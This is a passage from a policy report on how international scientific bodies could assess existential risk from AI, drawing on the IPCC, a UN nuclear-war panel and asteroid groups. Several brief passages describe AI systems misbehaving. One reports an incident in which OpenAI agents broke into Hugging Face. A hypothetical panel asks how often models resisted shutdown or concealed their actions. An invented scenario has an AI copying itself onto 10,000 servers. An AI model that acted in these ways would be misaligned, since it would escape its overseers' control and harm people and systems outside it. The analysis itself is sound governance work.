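- The Science Council was independent and inclusive, but its funding was less secure and it might struggle to deal with companies from a position of strength.

They advised against having the UN host the second report because they thought the UN would lack technical depth and its political work could compromise the scientists' independence. But if only one report were possible, they would have preferred a UN-led one.

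Governments then left the UN Panel's reports to scientists. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a panel might dilute the content on AI risks and also fail to gain the political legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 had little on extreme outcomes, which fits the first part of this warning. The September brief fits it less well. If Pouget and colleagues are right overall, it would be better to strengthen the International AI Safety Report than to add a unit to the UN Panel. Such a report could influence the UN without any formal link, as the British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change did in 2006.

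In April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN Panel's terms, Oxford researchers Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed writing four working groups into the resolution itself. Their paper, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, assigned the groups to capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. The group on capabilities and risks would agree on a definition of risk that included malicious use, malfunction and loss of control, and propose thresholds for judging how dangerous a system is. Its remit would cover existential risk without naming it.

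The plan is useful because it sets out who would do what:

- A council of 40 governments would approve the experts and the annual report.
- A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would appoint the working groups and draft the annual report.
- Each working group would have another 15 to 20 experts, who would meet every two weeks and report twice a year.
- The chair of a working group would have the final decision on topics for extra reports.

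Any government on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text, for example to delete a finding about extinction, would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 governments. A working group could also publish a preliminary draft of its report before the expert committee had commented, so everyone could see any later deletion. The resolution that governments adopted includes neither the council nor the four named groups.

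Existential risk features most prominently in a report by an expert panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a broad range of tasks. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) summarises the report. The experts, who included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the investor Jaan Tallinn, warned that AGI could arrive within this decade and listed loss of control and "existential threats to humanity" among its dangers.

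They made four proposals, which their chair, Glenn (2025), in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, sets out:

- a Global AGI Observatory to track progress and give governments early warnings
- an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible

Only the observatory resembles a scientific body, and the other three proposals are about regulation. The observatory would monitor progress towards AGI rather than existential risk specifically, and it might warn of a security problem that threatened nobody's survival. The experts published their report in May 2025. Three months later, governments left early warnings out of the UN Panel's mandate, so the observatory would do a job they had declined to give the Panel.

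The experts wrote the report for the Council of Presidents, which consists of the General Assembly's living former presidents and the current one (The Millennium Project, *Glenn speaking at the Council of Presidents of the UNGA*, 2025). The council's members do not speak for governments, so NDTV overstated the report's standing when it attributed the warning to the United Nations in *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*. A year after the report was published, Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, was still presenting the issue to the same council as an urgent one for the Assembly.

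The five plans are also not independent of one another. Robert Trager of Oxford co-wrote three of them. Bengio co-wrote the 2023 paper, sat on the AGI panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. People this close to the subject have repeatedly asked for broader bodies, perhaps because they think existential risk needs no body of its own, or perhaps only because they thought governments would never agree to one.

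### Access to companies' unpublished results

Any of these bodies would need to know what the most capable AI systems do, and much of that information belongs to the companies that build them. Pouget and colleagues list test results, capability data, usage figures, and observed effects as examples. Companies have little reason to publish poor test results, and results for unreleased models may never become public.

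Outsiders were bound to notice the Hugging Face break-in because it affected another company. If OpenAI's agents had tried to break in and failed, the evidence that they were pursuing the wrong goals would have been just as relevant to an assessment of loss of control, but it might have existed only in OpenAI's records.

Assessors also need to know how a company ran its tests. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the prompts can greatly alter a model's score. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot do something dangerous in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly without being able to help a novice make a weapon. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless assessors can see the questions, the number of attempts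 and the safeguards in place. Even complete access would not let them declare a system safe, which the UK's AI Security Institute has stated current evaluations cannot do.

A panel without legal powers can read what companies publish, ask them for more, and interview staff who are willing to talk. It can also ask the safety institutes, which have close ties to developers, but an institute would probably need a developer's permission to pass on confidential results. Morse and colleagues would let up to three experts with industry ties join each working group. Three would be 15 to 20 percent of a group. Their proposal also includes an advisory council of companies that would meet the panel's experts at least three times a year. These arrangements would bring in knowledge, but they would also give companies some influence over the findings.

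A trusted intermediary could also collect data from several companies and remove sensitive details before passing it on. Pouget and colleagues mention that legislators could encourage honest reporting through disclosure requirements and safe-harbour rules, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they disclose. The panel could not pass such laws itself. Readers could also often guess which company an anonymised result came from, because so few companies build frontier models.

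Existing laws that require companies to assess their risks might help a little. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 call for such assessments but largely leave the methods open. A panel that obtained reports from several companies might therefore find that each had measured something different.

Confidential evidence also conflicts with the way scientific panels establish trust, because a company may share its results only if outside reviewers cannot see them. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out procedures for what became the International AI Safety Report, promises an open process "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". Pouget and colleagues observe that the edition that followed relied entirely on published sources. Its writers therefore avoided the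 conflict by giving up confidential evidence. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. For example, a few vetted reviewers could check the raw results while the public saw a summary. This seems the best compromise available, though most readers would have to trust the reviewers' assessment.

A body with legal powers could require companies to cooperate. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which safety institutes would audit the largest AI projects and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a regulator could start work only once enough governments had signed the treaty. A scientific panel can start much sooner, but companies may refuse its requests.

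### An illustration: a working group on loss of control

Suppose that the members of the UN Panel agree in November 2026 to set up a working group on loss of control. They want its first findings in the annual report due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. This is an invented example, but the group's terms of reference might look like this:

- Subject: how AI systems could escape human direction, how difficult it would be to regain control, and which cases could become irreversible.
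- Exclusions: military AI, and recommendations to governments.
- Membership: six Panel members, one of whom is the chair, advised by fifteen outside experts. No more than three of the experts have ties to AI companies.
- Output: a chapter in each annual report, and a brief when an incident or a test result changes the group's conclusions.
- Evidence: published research, and unpublished results that at least two reviewers from outside the group can inspect.
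- Disagreement: the chapter presents every credible position and the evidence for it.
- Duration: two annual reports, after which the Panel renews the group or closes it.

The limit on industry ties and the rule about credible positions come from the Oxford plan. The phrase about irreversible cases matters most for existential risk, because without it the group could spend all its time on agents that engineers can switch off. Even with that phrase, the group would cover only part of the subject, because a permanent dictatorship could happen without a loss of control over AI.

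The Panel's own members could be the first to block the group. They need no permission from governments, but they have to agree among themselves. Some may feel that loss of control was already addressed in September. Others may come from countries that need help using AI more than they need warnings about it. If the Panel decided by consensus, a few members could stop the proposal or broaden the group's subject to "AI safety", which would make existential risk one topic among many again.

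A lack of money could also stop the group, which would need donors to pay for researchers and meetings. An AI company could legally contribute, but its support would taint the findings. The resolution lets the Panel consult outside experts only informally. They could supply material and criticise drafts, but the six Panel members would probably have to do the writing alongside their other jobs.

The group would also have only about 26 weeks, from November to May. Two rounds of review at the IPCC's pace would take 16 of them, leaving 10 to collect evidence and write. The group would almost certainly shorten the review, and critics could later use that against it.

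In December, the chair writes to the leading developers. She asks how often their models tried to avoid being shut down in tests, how often they concealed what they were doing, and whether any incidents remain unpublished. One company sends documents already on its website. Another offers a briefing if nobody quotes from it, and a third does not reply. The group cannot compel answers, but it can publish a list of its requests and the responses. The list would show governments where evidence is missing without recommending any policy. Publishing it might also make the companies less cooperative the following year.

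The group is likely to find the section on irreversible outcomes the hardest to draft. Some members may want to give a range of probabilities, while others may think any number would be guesswork. The terms of reference allow them to report both views, so a disagreement need not delay the chapter. The greater risk is that the text will be so cautious that officials cannot tell whether the experts are worried.

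The chapter then goes to the full Panel. If the members kept to their practice from July 2026, one objector could not veto it. But a larger group could postpone the chapter for a year or keep the chapter's main finding out of the executive summary, which is the part most officials read. The Oxford rule letting a working group publish a preliminary draft would make either move more embarrassing. The UN Panel's members could adopt a similar rule before the work began, when nobody knew what the chapter would contain.

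Governments that dislike the chapter cannot edit it, but they would have more influence over whether there is a second one. The General Assembly's review of the Panel could begin in September 2027, four months after the group's first findings reach the Dialogue.

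## How climate and other broad assessments handle extreme outcomes

The IPCC has written about possible disasters of unknown probability since its first assessment in 1990. These include the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet and a shutdown of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. The IPCC has never had a separate unit for such outcomes. Earlier assessments covered them in whichever chapter they came up, and the assessment now in preparation is the first to have a chapter devoted to them. No other broad scientific panel seems to have gone further, and none has a standing body on existential risk.

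The IPCC's record is still useful here because the panel has had to find ways to report dangers it could not quantify, and at least once it did so badly.

### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors rate their findings on two scales. Likelihood is the probability that something will happen or is true. Confidence describes how good the grounds for a finding are. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define the likelihood terms as follows:

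| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors who know the probability more precisely should give the figures instead of the words.

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. To choose one, the authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Evidence is strongest when several independent lines of good research produce consistent results. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report those two ratings instead of a confidence level.

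"Low confidence" in a forecast of disaster means that the grounds for the forecast are weak, not that the disaster is unlikely.

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science used both scales for the Atlantic currents. It expressed medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, and said that a collapse would very likely shift the tropical rain belt southwards and weaken the African and Asian monsoons. The report judged the effects of a collapse separately from whether it would happen, which was much less certain. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend considering this separation, particularly for outcomes with grave consequences.

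They also encourage authors to report the tails of a distribution, the improbable values at either end, because an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is large or irreversible. Authors may include low-confidence findings on "areas of major concern" if they explain why. Because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, the guidance suggests that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

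The likelihood scale is too coarse for the very worst outcomes. Its lowest band, "exceptionally unlikely", runs from zero to one percent, so it covers both a one-in-a-hundred chance of human extinction and a one-in-a-billion chance, although the first is ten million times the second. An author could avoid this by giving a numerical probability, but only when one is available.

When the processes behind an outcome are poorly known or impossible to measure, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell assessment authors to assign no confidence level and to explain the governing factors and key indicators instead. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. Assessors of extinction risk from AI would probably face this situation often. The rules would keep them from inventing a probability, but officials would still have to judge how worried to be from a description of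 mechanisms.

### The sea-level projection of 2007

In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea level would be 18 to 59 centimetres higher in the 2090s than in the last two decades of the twentieth century. The range covered six emissions scenarios, and its upper end came from the highest-emissions scenario.

These figures left out rapid changes in the flow of ice. Ice sheets lose mass both by melting and through glaciers that carry ice into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up, and the computer models of the time could not reproduce this. The figures were therefore based on ice continuing to flow at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003.

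The report disclosed the exclusion in the heading of the column of figures, and its text roughly estimated the possible effect. If ice flow increased in step with temperature, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres, taking the highest to nearly 80. The report added that larger values could not be excluded and that too little was known to give an upper bound.

Nevertheless, 59 centimetres looks like an upper bound, and a harbour engineer who copied it from the table could easily have taken it for one. It was also well below the 88 centimetres at the top of the range in the 2001 assessment, so a reader might have concluded that the danger had receded. (The two assessments treated uncertainty differently, which accounts for much of the gap.)

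Later assessments raised the numbers:

| Assessment | Rise by about 2100 with very high emissions | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 26–59 cm | Left out of the range and discussed in the text |
| 2013 | 52–98 cm | Partly included. A collapse of Antarctic ice resting below sea level could add up to several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 63–101 cm | Partly included. The authors could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, with low confidence |

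The base years and scenarios differ a little, so small differences between the rows are not meaningful. But the bottom of the 2021 range is above the top of the 2007 range. Nobody will know until 2100 which projection was right. Judged by the IPCC's later work, though, the 2007 range was too low because the IPCC left out of its figures a process it could not model.

*The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) draws on interviews with scientists involved to explain why the IPCC's 2007 authors made no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet when their predecessors had been willing to make one. It attributes the change partly to new information, which had made the older models look unreliable, and partly to whom the IPCC had chosen as authors and how it had divided them into writing groups. The 2001 report had a chapter on sea level alone. In 2007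 the IPCC spread the subject over chapters on ice, oceans and projections, and in 2013 it brought the separate chapter back.

This is probably the best evidence from climate science that a subject is assessed better when one group of authors is responsible for it. But it is only one case, and glaciologists had also built better models by 2013. A separate chapter in 2007 might have given a clearer warning, but it could not have given a reliable upper bound.

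### Storylines

The 2021 figure of nearly 2 metres came from a storyline, a method that suits outcomes without a usable probability. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) defines a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of how past events unfolded or how plausible future events might unfold. Researchers assign no probability to it in advance. They use it to understand what would drive the events and whether those drivers are plausible.

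The sea-level storyline runs roughly like this:

1. Emissions stay very high and the planet warms strongly.
2. The floating ice shelves around Antarctica break up earlier than most models project.
3. The shelves had been holding back the glaciers behind them, which now flow faster. In places the ground slopes downwards inland, so a retreating glacier exposes thicker ice and loses it more quickly. Tall cliffs of ice may also collapse under their own weight.
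4. Greenland loses ice faster than projected at the same time.

A reader can question each link separately. A glaciologist who doubts that ice cliffs would collapse in this way can accept the rest and estimate a smaller sea-level rise. Monitoring also becomes easier, because the break-up of the ice shelves would be visible before most of the rise occurred.

In the preface to that assessment, the IPCC lists storylines and "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" among its key new topics. The official definition of the second term includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known", so an event can be in the category even if nobody has shown it to be improbable.

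The drawback of a storyline is that it gives no probability, so a city choosing between higher sea walls and better hospitals cannot weigh it against a forecast. A detailed account of a disaster can also make the disaster seem more probable than it is, even though each added detail is another thing that has to happen for the account to come true.

### The least-drama study

The sea-level case may be part of a pattern. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists tend to underestimate change. They reviewed studies that compared earlier projections with later observations, and found that scientists had underestimated several important features of climate change more often than they had overestimated them. For example, Rahmstorf and colleagues showed in 2007 that the sea had risen by about 3.3 millimetres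 a year since 1993, while the central projection in the 2001 assessment implied less than 2.

They also looked at how scientists had handled two possible dramatic events, ozone loss over the Arctic and the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Their explanation is that scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, so they hold a surprising or frightening result to a higher standard of proof than a reassuring one, and that researchers who fear being called alarmist will tend to choose the lower estimate.

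The study makes it hard to argue that climate assessments routinely exaggerate, but it doesn't prove a general bias. Brysse and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the point, and acknowledge that scientists have sometimes overpredicted. The IPCC's best-known error was an overprediction. Its 2007 report on impacts said the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and in 2010 the IPCC admitted that this claim had no sound basis. Three of the study's four authors also wrote the interview study on West Antarctica, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

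These comparisons are also limited as evidence about existential risk, because most were of gradual trends that scientists could check within a couple of decades. Nobody can check a probability of extinction that way. It is reasonable to suspect that people who understate annual sea-level rise would also understate the worst case, but this is an inference. The members of a body on existential risk would probably be people who already worry about it, so they might lean towards overstating the risk, unlike a typical group of ice-sheet modellers.

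### The call for a report on catastrophic climate change

In *Climate Endgame*, published in August 2022, Kemp, Xu and colleagues ask whether climate change could lead to worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. They argue that hardly anyone has studied the question, though they don't claim that either outcome will happen. They cite the least-drama study as one reason for the neglect and say the IPCC's consensus procedures may make the problem worse.

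They propose research on four subjects:

- whether climate change could drive mass extinctions of species
- how it could cause mass death and illness among people
- how it could set off chains of conflict, political instability and financial crisis
- how to combine all this, together with other global dangers, in an "integrated catastrophe assessment"

The last item is close to what a dedicated body on AI would do. Kemp and colleagues also define their terms before using them, which the UN Panel did not do in July 2026. They define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, within years or decades.

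Kemp and colleagues' main institutional proposal was for the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change. None of its fourteen previous special reports was on this subject. Some people had already suggested a special report on tipping points for the seventh assessment cycle, and Kemp and colleagues wanted to widen its scope. They acknowledged that the IPCC had very few publications on catastrophic scenarios to assess, but expected a report to stimulate more research, as the 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming had done.

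That last argument deserves some weight. Governments asked for the 1.5 °C report during the 2015 Paris negotiations, when there was much less research on that level of warming, and scientists then did the research. But governments had just written the 1.5 °C target into a treaty, so modellers had a reason to study it, and they had models that could do so. It is less clear that a report on the collapse of civilization would have led to good research, because no comparable models exist for it.

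Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic Climate Risks Should Be Neither Understated nor Overstated*. They agreed that research on the worst outcomes has value, but they disagreed that scientists had neglected extreme scenarios and thought climate research already paid them too much attention. Thousands of studies used a scenario with very high emissions, which Burgess and colleagues considered implausible given recent trends in energy use.

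Kemp and colleagues replied in *Catastrophic Climate Risks Are Neglected, Plausible, and Safe to Study*, whose title lists its three points. *Betting on the Best Case* (Jehn et al., 2021) gives some support to the first. It compared how often IPCC reports mention different levels of warming with the probability of each level, and found that warming of 3 °C or more came up far less often than its probability would justify.

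The two sides were partly talking about different things. A scenario with very high emissions is an input to a model, and a researcher can use it to estimate wheat yields in 2050 without considering famine, war or collapse. Burgess and colleagues seem to be right that scientists have overused extreme emissions scenarios, and Kemp and colleagues seem to be right that scientists have neglected extreme consequences. A panel therefore can't assume that a large literature with extreme assumptions includes any assessment of the worst outcomes.

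### Tipping points in the seventh assessment

The IPCC did not produce the special report. When it asked governments what they wanted from its seventh assessment cycle, tipping points were among the three topics they mentioned most, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024). Argentina and Spain supported a special report on tipping points, and the Netherlands and Denmark wanted one that combined them with temporary overshoot of temperature targets. China preferred no further special reports, to limit the authors' workload. The United States thought the working groups could cover the topics in their main reports.

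In 2016 governments promised a special report on cities, and in the end they agreed on no other special report for the cycle (Bomzan and Bose, 2024, *Governments approve IPCC’s Cities Special Report outline after intense negotiations*). It would therefore be misleading to say that the IPCC refused to examine tipping points, when governments only declined to give them a separate volume.

In December 2024, experts met in Kuala Lumpur to draft the outline of the IPCC's physical-science report. The version that the IPCC (2025) put to governments included a Chapter 8 called "Abrupt changes, tipping points and high impact events in the Earth system". Governments negotiated the outline in Hangzhou the following February. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records that Saudi Arabia opposed concepts that in its view "remain uncertain", such as tipping points,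 and that India questioned whether the chapter should single them out. Singapore, Vanuatu, Brazil, Italy and others wanted to keep them, and the co-chairs pointed to the growing literature.

*IPCC approves Working Group report outlines* (Bose, 2025), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, gives the fullest account of the compromise. India and Saudi Arabia suggested replacing "tipping points" with high-impact, low-probability events. They also objected to a line committing the report to "case studies and storylines". India argued that storylines simplify complex phenomena, explore the limits of what is plausible and tend to be subjective. The co-chairs proposed "physical climate storylines" instead but failed to get agreement, and the word "storylines" was cut from the outline.

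The IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution* (2026) gives the final title, which mentions tipping points only as an example of critical thresholds, after abrupt changes and "low-likelihood high impact events". The chapter is to cover definitions, the limits of the evidence, consequences and whether they are reversible, critical thresholds, and indicators that could give early warning. So governments left the substance of the chapter largely intact, but they added "low-likelihood", which was not in the experts' draft, before anyone had begun to assess how likely the events are.

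At the same session, governments argued over an expert meeting on the subject. Saudi Arabia feared the meeting would overstate confidence in tipping points. Panama and Robert Vautard, one of the co-chairs, answered that the lack of consensus was the reason to bring experts together. Governments postponed the decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

The IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates climate research internationally, jointly sponsored a workshop in Paris in November 2025, just before the new assessment's lead authors first met. The organisers published the recommendations as the WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026). The IPCC has not endorsed them, but the participants included Chapter 8 authors and members of the IPCC's bureau.

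They objected to the phrase that governments had put into the title nine months earlier, because "low likelihood" gives the wrong impression that the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it to be low. They proposed "high impact potential" for events whose probability is not well known but whose impacts would be severe on a large scale. They also repeatedly recommended storylines for all three working groups, and suggested that authors compare the world with and without a given collapse. Scientists can evidently still use a method after governments delete its name from the outline, but they can no longer point to a mandate for it.

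The division of labour among the IPCC's working groups stands out as a difficulty for anyone designing a body on AI. Chapter 8 belongs to the working group on physical science. If the Atlantic currents shut down, a second group assesses what happens to harvests and cities, and a third assesses whether countries could still cut emissions. Participants in the WCRP and IPCC workshop pointed out that one society can absorb a physical shock that sends another, with a weaker government or economy, into a self-sustaining collapse. They asked for a framework that connects all three groups, because none of them covers the whole sequence.

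The UN Panel had the same problem in July 2026, when its report covered falling wages in one domain and concentrated power in another. The IPCC's experience suggests that a chapter on dangerous events solves only part of it. The IPCC assigned ice sheets and ocean currents to Chapter 8, but it has made no one responsible for the question Kemp and colleagues asked, whether civilization could collapse.

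The WCRP is meanwhile preparing its own scientific review of high-impact events, which it planned to submit for publication in 2026. The review would partly address the shortage of literature by pulling together scattered work on a neglected subject for the panel's authors to assess. No government needs to approve it, so objections like those raised in Hangzhou cannot delay it.

### Permanent units inside broad panels

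Some panels have permanent units besides their main writing groups. The most established is the IPCC's Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, which dates from 1998. It develops the methods and software that countries use to calculate and report their emissions. It has its own technical staff, and its co-chairs sit on the IPCC's bureau with those of the working groups. It has probably lasted more because governments need its guidelines to meet their treaty obligations than because of any rule of procedure.

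The task force also shows how questions outside a body's narrow mandate can delay its work. At the Hangzhou session, governments discussed its outline for a report on how to count carbon dioxide that companies remove from the air or the sea. Many objected to a volume on removing it from open water, because the technology was immature and its effects on marine life were poorly understood. The Netherlands proposed waiting for the working groups' drafts, since the task force had no mandate to assess those effects. Saudi Arabia, which had argued earlier in the week that neither feasibility nor the environment should matter in a report about methods, rejected the proposal as a "worrying precedent". Governments postponed the volume, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A body confined to loss of control over AI could have similar trouble if, for instance, its conclusions depended on how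 fast AI will improve and another group was responsible for assessing that.

IPBES, the biodiversity panel, also uses task forces, which have dealt with training, data, Indigenous and local knowledge, and scenarios and models. But when it wanted to examine a possible global catastrophe, it held a workshop instead of creating a new task force. In July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the workshop brought together 22 experts to examine how the destruction of nature contributes to pandemics, and IPBES published their report three months later. Like the UN Panel's brief on loss of control, this was a quick one-off response to an event that had already happened.

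These units provide resources such as methods, data or training to the rest of the panel or its member governments, while the working groups divide the field by subject. The IPCC, IPBES, the UN Panel on AI and the new panel on chemicals, waste and pollution all lack a permanent unit for outcomes above a certain level of severity. The reason to want such a unit is that it would cut across the existing subjects, but this would also make it awkward to fit in. The lack of a precedent does not show that it would fail, because no panel appears to have tried.

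The chemicals panel, whose founding document governments agreed on in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in June 2025, has the most explicit duty to look ahead. In the 2022 resolution that started the negotiations, the UN Environment Assembly listed "horizon scanning", a search for issues that policymakers will need to know about, first among the panel's functions. The Assembly gave this task to the panel as a whole and did not mention extreme outcomes, so the panel could find a catastrophic risk, but nobody has a duty to look for one. By contrast, governments left horizon scanning out of the UN Panel on AI's mandate.

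## International bodies devoted to nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics

The broad panels have no permanent unit for extreme outcomes, but three dangers have had their own international bodies. A UN panel is studying the effects of nuclear war, two linked groups deal with asteroids, and a board that is due to close in 2026 monitors how well the world has prepared for pandemics. None of these bodies is part of a larger scientific panel.

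The nuclear panel assesses the consequences of nuclear war, the asteroid groups calculate the probability of an impact and plan responses, and the pandemic board checks whether governments are ready. A body on existential risk from AI would face all of these tasks.

### From nuclear winter to a UN panel

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight the smoke from a nuclear war would block. Superinteressante's *O que é inverno nuclear?* recounts that they assumed fires would burn about a million square kilometres of forest and release 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke. Spread across the northern hemisphere, the smoke would cut sunlight at noon by 50 to 99 percent. A year later, a paper that the astronomer Carl Sagan co-wrote named the idea nuclear winter. In a nuclear winter, soot high in the atmosphere cools the ground, crops fail, and people starve even in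 countries that were not bombed.

The UN General Assembly passed resolutions on the climatic effects of nuclear war in 1985 and 1986, and experts completed a *Study on the Climatic and Other Global Effects of Nuclear War* in 1988. According to the United Nations, it was the last broad UN study of this kind for almost four decades. Climate models improved greatly in that time, but no UN body was responsible for rerunning the calculations.

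The effect of the early research is hard to judge. Superinteressante credits studies of nuclear winter with helping bring about the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. That treaty had many causes, and the UN study cannot have been one of them, because it came a year later.

The present panel on nuclear war grew out of a recommendation by scientists who advise the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Ireland and New Zealand turned it into a resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), which creates the panel. The Secretary-General appoints its 21 experts, who serve unpaid in a personal capacity. They are to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, locally, regionally and worldwide, in the days, weeks and decades after it. They may review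 existing studies and commission new ones, including computer modelling. The UN Panel on AI has no explicit power to commission studies.

Governments adopted the resolution on 24 December 2024 by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. The UN General Assembly record shows that France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, while China voted in favour. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States abstained in the November committee vote, where the count was 144 to 3 with 30 abstentions, and did not vote in December. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion* notes that the committee decides by majority, not consensus, so the nuclear powers could not block the panel.

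The campaign group Reaching Critical Will relays reports, in *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), that France and Britain urged their NATO allies to vote against the panel. If so, they had little success. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Greece among the NATO members that voted in favour.

### The British objections

Britain's ambassador for disarmament, David Riley, gave his government's reasons in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*. He said governments had acknowledged the devastation of nuclear war since 1968 and plenty of research existed, so a panel could not produce "new" evidence or bring disarmament closer. He also called the panel's objectives ill-defined and worried about the cost.

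Riley is right that nobody needs a panel to learn that nuclear war would be terrible. But its effects are much less certain than he implied. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, puts deaths from explosions in populated areas in the hundreds of millions. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, close to the whole population of the planet. Scientists can compute deaths from blast and burns fairly easily. To estimate the rest, they have to work through a chain of questions:

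1. Which targets would the two sides hit, and how much would there be to burn?
2. How much of it would catch fire, and how much smoke would the fires produce?
3. How high would the smoke rise, and how much would rain wash out?
4. How would the climate respond to the smoke that remained?
5. What would happen to harvests?

An error at any step carries over into the final number of deaths. For a country far from any likely target, whether a nuclear war would cause famine at home depends on these uncertain steps. Reaching Critical Will quotes a co-chair of the ban treaty's scientific advisers making this point about states that have done no studies of their own but would be "innocent bystanders in any nuclear war". Most countries are in a similar position on AI, since they have no leading AI company and no institute able to test the most capable models.

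Riley's complaint about vague objectives is weaker, because the resolution specifies the kinds of effects, the geographical scales and the periods to cover. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a web page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), also lists seven fields of research, from radiation to economics.

The panel's closeness to the cause of nuclear disarmament may be a more serious problem, which he did not raise. The resolution describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as part of the most effective guarantee against nuclear war. The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) reports that at the panel's first meeting, its co-deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a physician who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Tomonaga has better reason than almost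 anyone to hold that view, but whether nuclear war would cause extinction is one of the questions the panel would have to settle. Opponents of a body on existential risk from AI would look for similar quotations from its members.

### What the nuclear panel can and cannot do

The panel first met in New York in September 2025, under the physicist Ana María Cetto. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes a meeting at UN headquarters on 30 April 2026, during a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the panel's members consulted governments and outside groups. A statement from the disarmament office, UNODA (2026), refers to twenty members, one fewer than the resolution provides for. The panel's final report is due at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, so it cannot have changed anything yet.

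Ireland's representative called the panel "a one-time effort", according to the United Nations' *In 79 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 24 Drafts*. Unless governments extend its mandate, the new report could go out of date as the old one did. This would be a much bigger problem for AI, because a report on AI can be missing important developments within months.

No one can calculate how often nuclear wars occur, because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and the only attacks were the two bombs dropped on cities in 1945. The nuclear war panel does not have to estimate the likelihood of war, since its mandate covers only what would follow once one had begun.

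A body on AI could borrow part of this approach. Its members might be able to assess a specific failure even if they could not agree on whether an AI system will ever escape human control. Suppose an AI system had copied itself onto 10,000 rented servers in thirty countries. Engineers could study today whether the owners could find all the copies, how quickly they could switch them off, and which hospitals or payment systems would fail as a result. The approach works less well when the mechanism is in dispute, as with the gradual loss of human influence, because the assessors then have no agreed event to start from.

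Secrecy hampers the nuclear panel but probably doesn't prevent it from doing useful work. Governments don't publish their target lists, and the resolution only encourages them to share data. Researchers can still assume plausible targets and publish a range of results, because the way smoke and crops behave doesn't depend on who models them. AI companies' secrets, by contrast, include the properties of the systems that assessors would need to understand.

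Neither the nuclear panel nor the UN Panel on AI has the job of examining whether AI could give a commander a false warning of attack. The nuclear panel covers the effects of a nuclear war, not its causes, and the UN Panel on AI has to leave out military uses.

### Two bodies for asteroids

The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space endorsed two groups on asteroids in 2013. NASA coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), whose observatories and specialists find asteroids and calculate their orbits. The European Space Agency (ESA) chairs the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies consider whether to send a spacecraft to inspect or deflect an asteroid. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs is the planning group's secretariat and passes the network's warnings to governments.

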